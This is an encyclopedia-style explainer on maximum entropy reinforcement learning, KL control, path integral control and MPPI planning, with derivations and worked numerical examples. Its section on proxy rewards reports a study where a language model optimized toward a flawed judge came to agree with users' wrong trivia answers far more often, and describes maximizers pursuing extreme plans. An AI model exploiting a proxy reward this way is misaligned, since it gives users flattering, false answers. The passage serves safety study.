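# Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL control and information-theoretic bounded rationality

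## Trading reward against distance from a starting distribution

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, usually a computer program, can learn to act well from numerical rewards. In its standard form, the agent's only aim is the highest expected total reward. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL control and information-theoretic bounded rationality are closely related alternatives in which the agent gives up some reward to keep its behavior random or close to a starting distribution over actions. Engineers use these methods to control robots and fine-tune language models. The methods also interest people who want AI systems that do a job without going to extremes.

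The central formula, which physicists know as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, has turned up in several fields. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) reached it independently in control theory, Ziebart (2010) derived it for agents with an entropy bonus, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Ziebart's work grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behavior. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, links that problem to dynamic discrete choice, a family of economic models of people making decisions over time. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, recast the approach as a problem in probability.

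### States, rewards and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The model assumes that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state.

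The reward at a single step can mislead. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns a high reward now, but if the battery is low the drone may soon lose power and fail its mission. A detour to the charging station costs reward at first and may earn more in the end. The agent therefore maximizes the return, a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

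r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. At γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer one direction, since it can eventually reach the goal either way. At γ = 0.9, each extra step reduces the remaining value by a tenth, so the agent takes the shortest path.

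A value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy. Its companion, the Q-function, gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The equation replaces a sum over infinitely many steps with a relation between a state and its possible successors. It also suggests an iterative solution, which starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. If γ is below 1, the largest error shrinks every round. This procedure requires the transition probabilities and the rewards. Rawat explains that reinforcement learning solves the same equation from sampled experience, one observed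 transition at a time.

Everything below changes the maximum in that equation. Murphy notes that any finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy. An agent with the right values therefore has no reason to randomize under the ordinary theory. If designers want varied behavior, they have to change the objective so that it rewards variety.

### Entropy and KL divergence

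Entropy measures how random a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A deterministic policy has entropy 0, and a uniform choice among k actions has entropy log k, the highest possible. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which actions have them.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy π has moved from a base policy p:

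KL(π‖p) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a)/p(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times as likely an action is under π as under the base policy p. If π gives any probability to an action that p rules out, the divergence is infinite. For actions that are merely rare under p, it grows slowly with rarity. A policy that always takes an action with base probability 1 in 100 has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base probability is 1 in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats, which is three times as large for an action ten thousand times rarer.

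### Solving the one-step problem

Take a single decision with no future, so that the state drops out of the notation. The agent maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty:

F(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π‖p)

This quantity is called the free energy, a name from physics, where it often has the opposite sign. The temperature λ is the amount of expected reward that the agent must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. Notation varies a good deal between papers, and β may denote either λ or 1/λ.

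The probabilities must sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier ν enforces this. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, set out the steps. Add ν(Σ_a π(a) − 1) to the objective, differentiate with respect to each π(a), and set the result to zero:

r(a) − λ[ log(π(a)/p(a)) + 1 ] + ν = 0

Rearranging gives log π(a) = log p(a) + r(a)/λ + c, where c is the same for every action. Exponentiate, and choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

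π_λ(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r/λ)]

Here E_p is the average under the base policy. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Expected reward is linear in π and the KL term is strictly convex, so the solution is the only maximum.

The optimal value follows by substitution. Under the tilted policy log(π_λ(a)/p(a)) equals r(a)/λ − log Z, so the penalty λKL equals the expected reward minus λ log Z. Subtract it from the expected reward, and what remains is

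F(π_λ) = λ log Z = λ log E_p[exp(r/λ)]

Dymetman reaches the same result without calculus, by an identity that holds for every policy π:

F(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π_λ)

Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_λ. Any other policy's objective is lower by exactly λ times its divergence from the tilted policy π_λ. This matters in practice because a neural network can rarely represent π_λ perfectly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, within any restricted class of policies, the one with the best objective also has the smallest divergence from π_λ.

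Under this formula, an action with base probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Two actions with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the base policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues stress this because it means the ideal solution does not suppress unusual answers that are just as correct as common ones. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a temperature means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

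Designers may prefer a fixed limit on KL divergence to a penalty, and maximize expected reward subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ ε. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that when this constraint binds, the optimal policy is again an exponential tilt, with the temperature set so that KL(π‖p) = ε. If ε is large enough to let the agent always choose the best action, the constraint has no effect and the agent simply maximizes expected reward.

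At high temperature the factor exp(r(a)/λ) approaches 1 for every action, so the policy approaches p and the optimal value approaches the average reward under p. At low temperature the term with the highest reward dominates the sum, so the policy concentrates on the best action that has nonzero probability under p, and the optimal value approaches that action's reward. When several actions tie for the best, infinitely many mixtures of them earn the same expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the KL term singles out one of these mixtures. In the low-temperature limit, the policy chooses among the tied actions in proportion to their probabilities under p.

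All of this describes the optimum, which real training only approximates. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that practitioners don't always include an explicit KL term when training language models. They still consider the tilt a reasonable description because training starts from the base policy and rarely runs to convergence. That is a plausible modeling choice, but not a proof about any particular trained system.

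### Three actions worked through

Suppose an agent has three actions with base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. The base policy earns 0.12 on average. At λ = 1 the tilt multiplies the probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e³, or about 1, 2.72 and 20.1. The products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, which sum to 1.346. Dividing by that sum gives the policy (0.669, 0.182, 0.149).

| Base policy | λ | Tilted policy | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | Optimal value |
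|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 10 | (0.888, 0.098, 0.013) | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 1 | (0.669, 0.182, 0.149) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.5 | (0.161, 0.119, 0.720) | 2.28 | 2.84 | 0.86 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 3.00 | 4.61 | 2.54 |
| Uniform | 1 | (0.042, 0.114, 0.844) | 2.65 | 0.57 | 2.07 |

The change between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 is abrupt. Halving the temperature squares the multiplier on the third action, from about 20 to about 403, and raises its probability from 15% to 72%. Because its base probability is 1 in 100, its density ratio rises from 15 to 72. As λ decreases, the second action's probability first rises, because its reward is higher than the common action's, and then falls, because the third action's multiplier grows faster. Anyone who tunes λ in small steps should expect behavior to change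 little over long ranges of λ and sharply over a short one.

### An entropy bonus as a special case

Many algorithms name no base policy at all. They add λH(π) to the expected reward, a plain bonus for randomness. In a one-step problem with k actions this is a KL penalty in disguise. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each action probability 1/k. Then

KL(π‖u) = Σ_a π(a) log( kπ(a) ) = log k − H(π)

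and so expected reward plus λH(π) equals expected reward minus λKL(π‖u), plus the constant λ log k. A constant does not affect which policy is best. Both objectives therefore have the same solution, π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/λ), often under the name softmax. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the relation from the other side: KL control generalizes maximum entropy reinforcement learning to informed starting distributions, such as that of a pretrained language model.

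The optimal values differ by the constant. In the three-action example with a uniform base and λ = 1, the optimal value is 2.07 for the KL version and 3.17 for the entropy version. The latter exceeds the highest available reward because the agent also receives a bonus for its remaining 0.52 nats of entropy. In general, the optimal value of the entropy version is λ log Σ_a exp(r(a)/λ), a smooth approximation to the maximum reward. Sequential methods replace the max in the Bellman equation with a soft value of this kind.

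Murphy compares the softmax rule with a cruder one, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks one uniformly at random. With two actions and a 10% chance of a random pick, the cruder rule chooses the better action 95% of the time, whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The softmax rule randomizes more when the estimated rewards are close and a wrong choice would lose little reward. At λ = 1, it chooses the better action 55% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

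Using a uniform base is also a choice, and it can strongly affect the result, as the last row of the table shows. With the same rewards and temperature, the third action gets 84% of the probability from a uniform base and 15% from the skewed one. An entropy bonus is equivalent to using a uniform base, so it doesn't distinguish ordinary actions from strange ones.

### Proxy rewards and mild optimization

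Safety researchers care about these trade-offs because an agent's reward is often only a proxy for what its designers want, and the action with the highest proxy reward may be one nobody wanted. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. An automated judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the exponential tilt exactly instead of training toward it. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting toward the judge at λ = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The judge had looked fairly accurate on the model's usual outputs because the answers it overrated were rare, but optimization made those answers common. This happened even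 though the objective included a KL penalty, so including one is not enough to prevent the problem.

Designers would instead like an agent that does its task adequately without searching for extreme solutions. The safety literature calls this property mild optimization. The entry *Mild optimization* on the discussion site LessWrong gives the example of a capable AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, rather than searching through strange plans for a slightly better score.

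A modest goal does not by itself limit how hard an agent optimizes. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximizer still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and it may go to great lengths to gain the difference. A satisficer, which accepts any plan above a threshold, fares better, but an objection raised on LessWrong is that an extreme plan also clears the threshold, as does a plan to build a maximizer. Aiming for low impact does not limit optimization either. An agent that tries as hard as it can to reduce its side effects is still optimizing without limit, and any flaw in its measure of impact is subject to the same optimization pressure.

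LessWrong lists "soft optimization" among the synonyms, but the term describes a mechanism rather than the aim of a mild result. A soft optimizer chooses at random, with better options more likely, as every tilted policy in the table does. Whether the result is mild depends on the temperature, the base policy and the size of the errors in the reward. Suppose the third action's reward of 3 is a mistake and its true worth to the designers is −3. The base policy's true average is then 0.06. The average falls to −0.27 at λ = 1 and to −2.04 at λ = 0.5, although the agent still chooses at random and is still penalized for every nat of divergence from the base policy.

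## KL control: decision problems with a linear solution

The exponential tilt solves a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, the agent again has to solve a Bellman equation that contains a maximum, which usually requires a search over actions. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) introduced a class of problems that needs no such search, because a change of variable makes the Bellman equation linear. This approach, called KL control, relies on a strong assumption about how much of the world's randomness the agent can change.

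### Reshaping a Markov chain

The construction starts from a Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state s to state s′ with fixed probability p(s′|s). These passive dynamics play the part of the base policy, except that they are a distribution over next states instead of actions. In each state the controller replaces p(·|s) with a distribution u(·|s) of its own choosing. The one restriction is that a transition with probability zero under p keeps probability zero, so the controller cannot jump straight to a distant goal. Each step costs

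q(s) + KL(u(·|s)‖p(·|s))

where q(s) ≥ 0 is the cost of being in state s. Work in this field usually minimizes costs where the previous section maximized rewards, and Todorov sets the temperature to 1.

Todorov describes the KL term as a payment. Before each move, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to log(u(s′|s)/p(s′|s)), and then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is negative for states that the controller has made less likely. The average payment equals the KL divergence.

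*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The controller does best by lowering the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.50 on average, and making tails certain costs log 2, or 0.69.

### Deriving the linear equation

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s until the chain reaches a goal state, where costs stop and v = 0. The Bellman equation is

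v(s) = q(s) + min_u [ KL(u(·|s)‖p(·|s)) + Σ_s′ u(s′|s) v(s′) ]

Todorov calls z(s) = exp(−v(s)) the desirability of state s. It is 1 at a goal and close to 0 where the remaining cost is high.

For a given v, minimizing the bracket is the one-step problem from the previous section, with −v(s′) as the reward and λ = 1. The best transitions are therefore an exponential tilt of the passive dynamics:

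u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / N(s), where N(s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The bracket then equals −log N(s), so the Bellman equation becomes v(s) = q(s) − log N(s). Changing signs and exponentiating both sides gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

or z = GPz, where P is the matrix of passive transition probabilities and G is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(−q(s)). The unknown z appears only to the first power, so ordinary linear algebra can find it.

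The simplest method sets z to 1 everywhere and repeatedly multiplies it by GP. If the chain can reach a goal from every state, this always converges to the unique solution, and the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. Convergence is faster when state costs are high or the passive dynamics often reach a goal. In Todorov's simulations on random problems, larger problems did not systematically need more rounds. Alternatively, z can be found directly by solving a single linear system. Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision processes, has to solve a linear system to evaluate each successive policy.

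### Two states and a goal

Take a chain with states A and B and a goal G. From A the chain stays put or moves to B, with probability 1/2 each. From B it moves back to A or on to G, again with probability 1/2 each. Every step outside G costs 1. Since z_G = 1, the linear equations are

z_A = e⁻¹(½z_A + ½z_B)  
z_B = e⁻¹(½z_A + ½)

The first gives z_A ≈ 0.225 z_B, and substituting that into the second gives z_B ≈ 0.192 and z_A ≈ 0.043.

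| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps to G, no control | 6 | 4 |
| Desirability z | 0.043 | 0.192 |
| Optimal total cost v | 3.14 | 1.65 |
| Controlled chance of moving toward G | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Expected steps to G, with control | 2.32 | 1.10 |

At B the two possible next states have weights ½ × 0.043 and ½ × 1, so the chance of reaching the goal on the next move rises from 0.5 to about 0.96. The total cost from A is 3.14, of which 2.32 is step cost and 0.82 is KL cost. The controller leaves a 4% chance of going the wrong way at B because removing it would increase the KL cost by more than it would reduce the step cost.

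### Horizons, averages and discounting

Designers can add up costs in other ways. Todorov works out four cases, all with the same derivation:

| How costs add up | Equation for z |
|---|---|
| Total until a goal is reached (first exit) | z = GPz |
| Total over a fixed number of steps (finite horizon) | z_t = GPz_{t+1} |
| Long-run average c per step | e^(−c) z = GPz |
| Total with discount factor γ | z = GP(z^γ) |

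With a finite horizon, the controller works backward from the final costs, using one matrix multiplication per step. In the average-cost case, the largest eigenvalue of GP is e^(−c), where c is the optimal average cost, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the optimal behavior.

Discounting makes the equation nonlinear. It multiplies the future cost by γ before the tilt exponentiates it, so the sum contains exp(−γv(s′)), which is z(s′) raised to the power γ. Todorov observed that repeated substitution still converges quickly, but the eigenvalue methods and the results on combining solutions no longer apply. Treating 1−γ as the chance that the process ends at each step, and adding that ending to the passive dynamics, would give a linear equation for a different problem, in which the controller can make the ending more likely at a KL cost.

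Much of reinforcement learning uses discounting, so this is a real restriction, and it remains in recent work. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linearly solvable problems to build descriptions of an environment that take its rewards into account, and sets γ = 1 as standard. It also assumes negative rewards in every non-terminal state, as does *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

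### Todorov's tests

Todorov's first application was finding shortest paths in a graph. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the edges, and every step outside the destination carries a penalty of ρ. The KL penalty for a single step is at most −log of the smallest transition probability, so as ρ grows it becomes negligible relative to ρ, and v(s)/ρ approaches the number of steps on the shortest path. In the chain above, the true distances are 2 from A and 1 from B. At ρ = 1 the estimates are 3.14 and 1.65. At ρ = 10 they are 2.14 and 1.07, which round down to the true distances.

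On a small grid, ρ = 50 reproduced all the shortest paths exactly. Todorov's 2009 paper repeated the test on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 connections. With ρ = 40, rounding down gave every distance correctly, about five times faster than an exact dynamic programming method. If ρ is too large, exp(−ρ) becomes too small for the computer to represent, but Todorov found a comfortable range that avoided both this problem and the errors caused by a small ρ. The comparison did not include dedicated shortest-path algorithms. The router map also suited repeated multiplication, which carries information about the destination only one edge further per round, because no router was more than 15 steps from the destination. A long, thin network would need many more rounds.

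The second test used ordinary decision problems with a short list of actions. For each state, Todorov solves for passive dynamics and a state cost that give every original action, treated as a choice of transition probabilities, its original cost. The new problem is an approximation because the controller can also choose transition probabilities that match none of the original actions. In a grid world with obstacles, random costs and actions that worked 80% of the time, the optimal values of the two problems were closely correlated (R² = 0.986).

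A high correlation between values does not guarantee good decisions, and Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. The 2009 paper therefore also tested the policy from the approximation on a problem about when to pay for repairs to a deteriorating machine. That policy cost 0.9% more than the optimum, while a random policy cost 64% more. This is good evidence that the approximation works on this problem, but one small example is little evidence of how often it would fail elsewhere.

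The third test was of learning without a model. Z-learning observes a state s, its cost q and the next state s′, and updates its estimate with a step size η:

z(s) ← (1−η) z(s) + η exp(−q) z(s′)

The usual alternative, Q-learning, estimates a value for every state-action pair and takes a minimum over actions at each update. Z-learning needs only one number per state and no minimum. It can learn the optimal values from samples of the uncontrolled chain, without following the optimal policy. In the 2006 experiments, the two methods converged equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

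These comparisons favored Z-learning by design. Todorov built pairs of problems with identical optimal values, but each pair began with a problem that met the assumptions of KL control. Z-learning could use the known form of the control cost, while Q-learning had to learn the effects of separate actions. Z-learning is also less simple when the agent gathers data with its improving policy instead of the passive dynamics. The algorithm must then reweight each observation by the ratio of its passive probability to its controlled probability, which requires a model of the passive dynamics.

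### Combining solutions

A weighted sum of solutions to a linear equation is also a solution. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov uses this to build controllers for new tasks from old ones. The tasks must share the same passive dynamics and the same running costs, and differ only in the final costs f_k(s) at the states where an episode ends. If the new task's final cost f satisfies

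exp(−f(s)) = Σ_k w_k exp(−f_k(s))

then its desirability is z(s) = Σ_k w_k z_k(s) in every state. The new optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones, with weights w_k z_k(s)/Σ_j w_j z_j(s) that change from state to state. An old controller therefore counts for more in states from which its own task is cheap to complete.

Suppose a single state leads to a left or a right exit with probability 1/2 each, and the step has cost 1. A task that allows only the left exit has desirability z = ½e⁻¹ ≈ 0.184 and cost 1.69, and so does a task that allows only the right exit. For a task that allows either exit, the desirabilities add up to 0.368, which gives a cost of exactly 1. This is the step cost alone, because the controller doesn't need to change the exit probabilities.

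The rule thus combines alternative tasks, such as "reach this target or that one". It does not combine objectives that the agent must satisfy together, because it adds exponentiated final costs, not the costs themselves. Todorov applied it to a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million discrete states. Mixing the controllers for two distant targets produced a controller that moved the hand to either target, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand on the way.

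Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, built a multitask system on the same property. Their simulated arm learned to reach individual points, and could then reach for a rectangle without further training because the new task could be expressed as a weighted sum of the learned ones. When no exact combination exists, the system uses the closest one it can find, and its behavior is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Saxe and colleagues also stacked such modules, so that a higher level sets the tasks that a lower level combines.

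### Risk-averse and risk-seeking control

KL control minimizes expected cost, but designers may also care about how much the cost varies. A common risk-sensitive objective is (1/α) log E[exp(α × total cost)]. For small α, this is roughly the expected total cost plus a term proportional to α times the variance of the total cost. The agent therefore avoids variable costs when α is positive and seeks them when α is negative. If this objective were combined with the KL penalty, the equation would in general no longer be linear.

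Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, restored it by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that some safety proposals also use:

D_α = 1/(α(α−1)) × log Σ_s′ p(s′|s)^α u(s′|s)^(1−α)

As α approaches 0, this becomes KL(u‖p), which recovers the original theory. For any α other than 1, the variable z = exp((α−1)v) satisfies z(s) = exp((α−1)q(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s)z(s′). This equation is linear in z, as before, so solutions still combine by addition.

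Dvijotham and Todorov also interpret a positive α as a game. The controller proposes transition probabilities, and an adversary then changes them to raise the cost, subject to a KL penalty. The adversary grows stronger as α increases. At α = 1, the optimal value equals the average state cost of the uncontrolled chain, so control brings no net benefit.

Their experiment placed a point mass on terrain with two hills and rewarded it for staying high. One hill was slightly taller but steep, so a small disturbance could push the mass off. Small changes in α changed which hill the controller preferred. At α = 0.1 it kept to the lower, broader hill, at α = 0 it divided its time almost equally between the two, and at α = −0.1 it favored the taller one.

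### Control over nature's randomness

KL control lets the controller choose any distribution over next states that the passive dynamics allow, so it does not distinguish randomness in the agent's choices from randomness in the world. Todorov acknowledged in 2009 that this was a significant limitation, because the controller and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions.

KL control can seriously underestimate the cost of a risky action when it treats chance events as part of the passive dynamics. Suppose a drone can take a calm route that always costs 2, or a short route where a gust is equally likely to carry it to its target at no cost or cause a crash that costs 10. The short route costs 5 on average. If the wind is part of the passive dynamics, KL control values the route at −log(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.69. This is the KL cost of making the good gust almost certain, which no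 drone can do. With equal base probabilities for the two routes, the resulting policy takes the short one 79% of the time, while a policy that uses the true average of 5 takes it 5% of the time. The same optimism about luck appears in methods that treat control as probabilistic inference. Raising α doesn't fully correct it, because α applies equally to the agent's choices and to the wind.

The assumption is harmless when the agent's actions have deterministic outcomes. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, show that KL control is then equivalent to an ordinary deterministic problem with an entropy bonus. All the randomness comes from the policy, which the agent controls. This is true of a language model writing text, because choosing a word fully determines the text after that step.

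In *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, Bušić and Meyn (2018) object that in the original formulation, a controller for a car on a hill "would modify the weather". They therefore split the state into a part that the controller influences and a part, such as wind, that follows its own fixed probabilities. *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the same split. The optimal policy is still an exponential tilt, but the controller averages the future value over what nature might do before exponentiating. In the drone example, it would use 5 instead of 0.69.

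Averaging inside the exponential makes the equation nonlinear in z, so the eigenvector method no longer applies. Bušić and Meyn instead multiply the state reward by a weight ζ, which has the same role as 1/λ. At ζ = 0 the agent follows the passive dynamics and the solution is trivial. They derive a differential equation for how the solution changes as ζ grows, and solve it starting from ζ = 0. One run gives the optimal policy for every weight along the way, so a designer can see what each level of control effort achieves.

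Their test was a drone crossing a 15 × 15 grid in one of five wind patterns, which gives 1,125 states. Far from the target the drone made little effort, most likely because it was waiting for a helpful wind, which is sensible when it can't change the wind itself. A standard laptop found the policies in under an hour. That is slow compared with Todorov's linear solver, which took two minutes for 20 million states, even allowing for different hardware and code.

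Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, examine the same assumption for systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Even in a simple linear system with Gaussian noise, a controller that acts before it sees the noise can't reduce the variance of the next state below that of the noise. They prove that, for a broad class of systems, a controller that knew each random disturbance before acting could achieve the transitions the original theory prescribes.

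In Ito and Kashima's reformulation, the system responds deterministically to its input, and the reference for the KL penalty is the same system driven by random inputs. The controller then changes only the distribution of its own inputs, and the equation stays linear. The main condition is that the controller must be able to choose every random input in the reference. With continuous inputs, there must also be as many control dimensions as state dimensions, and the effect of an input must be smooth and reversible. Many machines have too few control dimensions because they have fewer motors than moving parts. These extra conditions don't apply to a finite set of inputs. Ito and Kashima used 21 possible forces to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and the pole stayed near upright, with some wobble from the policy's randomness. The fast solution requires leaving outside disturbances out of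 the model, so an engineer who has to plan for wind still needs a method like Bušić and Meyn's.

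## Path integral control and planning by weighted random trials

Todorov's linear equation applies to systems that move in discrete steps. Path integral control, which the physicist Hilbert Kappen published in 2005, applies the same change of variable to systems that move continuously and are disturbed by noise, such as robots and vehicles. Its solution is an average over random paths, so a computer can estimate it by simulation. Engineers have since turned this idea into a widely used planning method for robots.

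### A linear equation for continuous motion

Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, considers a state x that changes according to

dx = (b(x,t) + Bu) dt + dξ

The drift b describes what the system does on its own. The controller chooses u, the matrix B converts it into motion, and dξ is Gaussian noise with covariance ν per unit of time. The controller minimizes the expected value of an end cost φ plus a running cost V(x,t) + ½uᵀRu. The functions b, V and φ can be almost anything, but the control must enter the motion linearly and its cost must be quadratic.

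Let J(x,t) be the lowest expected cost from state x at time t. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. In one dimension with B = 1, and with primes for derivatives in x, it reads

−∂J/∂t = min_u [ ½Ru² + V + (b + u)J′ + ½νJ″ ]

The minimum is at u = −J′/R, which pushes the state toward lower cost. Substituting this back leaves the term −(J′)²/(2R), which makes the equation nonlinear. Kappen then writes J = −λ log ψ. The second derivative J″ now produces a squared term of its own, and the two squared terms cancel if λ = νR. What remains is linear in ψ:

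∂ψ/∂t = (V/λ)ψ − bψ′ − ½νψ″

The function ψ plays the part of Todorov's desirability z. The equation has the solution

ψ(x,t) = E₀[exp(−S/λ)]

where E₀ is the average over random paths that start at x with no control, and S is a path's end cost plus its accumulated V. The optimal cost is therefore J = −λ log E₀[exp(−S/λ)]. This is the optimal value from the one-step problem with the sign reversed, with whole paths in place of actions and the uncontrolled system as the base policy. The quadratic control cost equals λ times the KL divergence of the controlled paths from the uncontrolled ones.

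The best control is also an average. Each uncontrolled path begins with a small random push, and the controller averages these pushes with weights exp(−S/λ). If paths that begin with a push to the left tend to end well, the controller steers left.

### The condition on noise and control cost

With several dimensions, the squared terms cancel only if a single number λ satisfies

ν = λBR⁻¹Bᵀ

In one dimension such a λ always exists. In general the condition rules out noise in any direction that the controller cannot push, such as a sideways gust on a car that can only drive forward. If each control acts on its own direction, the condition also requires the control cost to be higher where the noise is lower. A problem with two motors that have the same control cost but different noise levels therefore can't be stated in this form. The noise and the control cost also determine the temperature,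 so it can't be chosen freely.

Like Todorov's assumption, the condition means that the controller can imitate the noise. Here the noise arrives as a stream of small pushes that the controller can counter at the stated control cost, so the condition does not create the optimism about luck seen in the drone example. J is the true minimum expected cost of the problem as posed.

Real problems rarely satisfy the condition, as Anderson, Das and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control*. Engineers have two simple workarounds. They can let the noise determine the control cost, which sets that cost too high and makes the controller too passive, or they can assume more noise than there is, which makes it too cautious. Both workarounds solve a harder problem than the real one, so the resulting cost is an upper bound on the true optimum. Anderson and colleagues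 search the range between these extremes for the lowest bound, but they tested the search only on a simple linear system.

### Delaying a choice between two targets

Noise can change which plan is best. Kappen gives the example of a spider that can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. A sober spider takes the bridge because it is shorter, but a drunk one should walk around the lake. The spider also has to decide when to commit to a route.

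Kappen (2004), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, solves a version of this timing problem exactly. A particle must pass through one of two tiny openings at x = 1 and x = −1, with time T left before it reaches them. The optimal control is

u = (1/T) [ tanh(x/(νT)) − x ]

Near the middle, tanh(x/(νT)) is about x/(νT), so the control pushes the particle back to the middle when νT is above 1 and toward the nearer opening when νT is below 1. For ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.1, the control is −0.025 at T = 2 and +0.195 at T = 0.5. Without noise, the control would already push toward the nearer opening at T = 2, with a value of +0.45.

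For a given T, the critical noise level is ν = 1/T. Above this level, the controller waits, because random motion will probably carry the particle close to one of the openings anyway and early effort to choose a side would often be wasted. Below it, the controller commits to one side. Physicists call this change symmetry breaking because the best position to aim for moves from the midpoint to one side. If the noise is constant, the controller switches from waiting to committing as T shrinks.

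### Sampling paths efficiently

Most of the paths simulated to estimate ψ can contribute nothing to the estimate. In another of Kappen's examples, a particle moves toward a wall with two openings while noise deflects it sideways. A path that hits the wall has infinite cost, so it gets zero weight. Even with 100,000 uncontrolled paths per starting point, some estimates of J were off by as much as 6.

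Importance sampling concentrates the simulations on the paths that contribute most to the average. Kappen simulated paths guided toward one of the openings, then multiplied each path's weight by its probability without guidance divided by its probability with guidance. This correction leaves the average being estimated unchanged. With only 100 guided paths per starting point, the largest error fell to about 0.1.

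Kappen and Ruiz (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, show that the best control for guiding the sampling is the optimal control. Under that control every path has the same corrected weight, so a single path would give the exact answer. The optimal control isn't known in advance, so practical methods alternate between sampling with the current control and using the samples to improve it. They report that researchers used this kind of adaptive sampling to coordinate teams of 10 to 20 quadrotors, with replanning during flight.

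### Model predictive path integral control

The most widely used descendant is model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, which Grady Williams and colleagues developed for autonomous driving. It works with plans, meaning lists of controls for the next H time steps. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization*, describe the standard loop:

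1. Start from a current plan μ.
2. Draw N plans u₁, …, u_N from a Gaussian distribution centered on μ with covariance Σ.
3. Simulate each plan from the present state and add up its cost C(u_i).
4. Give each plan a weight proportional to exp(−C(u_i)/λ), scaled so that the weights sum to one.
5. Replace μ with the weighted average of the sampled plans.
6. Apply the first control, observe the new state, shift the plan forward by one step, and repeat.

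Some implementations repeat steps 2 to 5 several times before acting. The algorithm never differentiates the cost, so it can use a simulator in which objects collide or the cost changes abruptly. Graphics processors can run the simulations in parallel.

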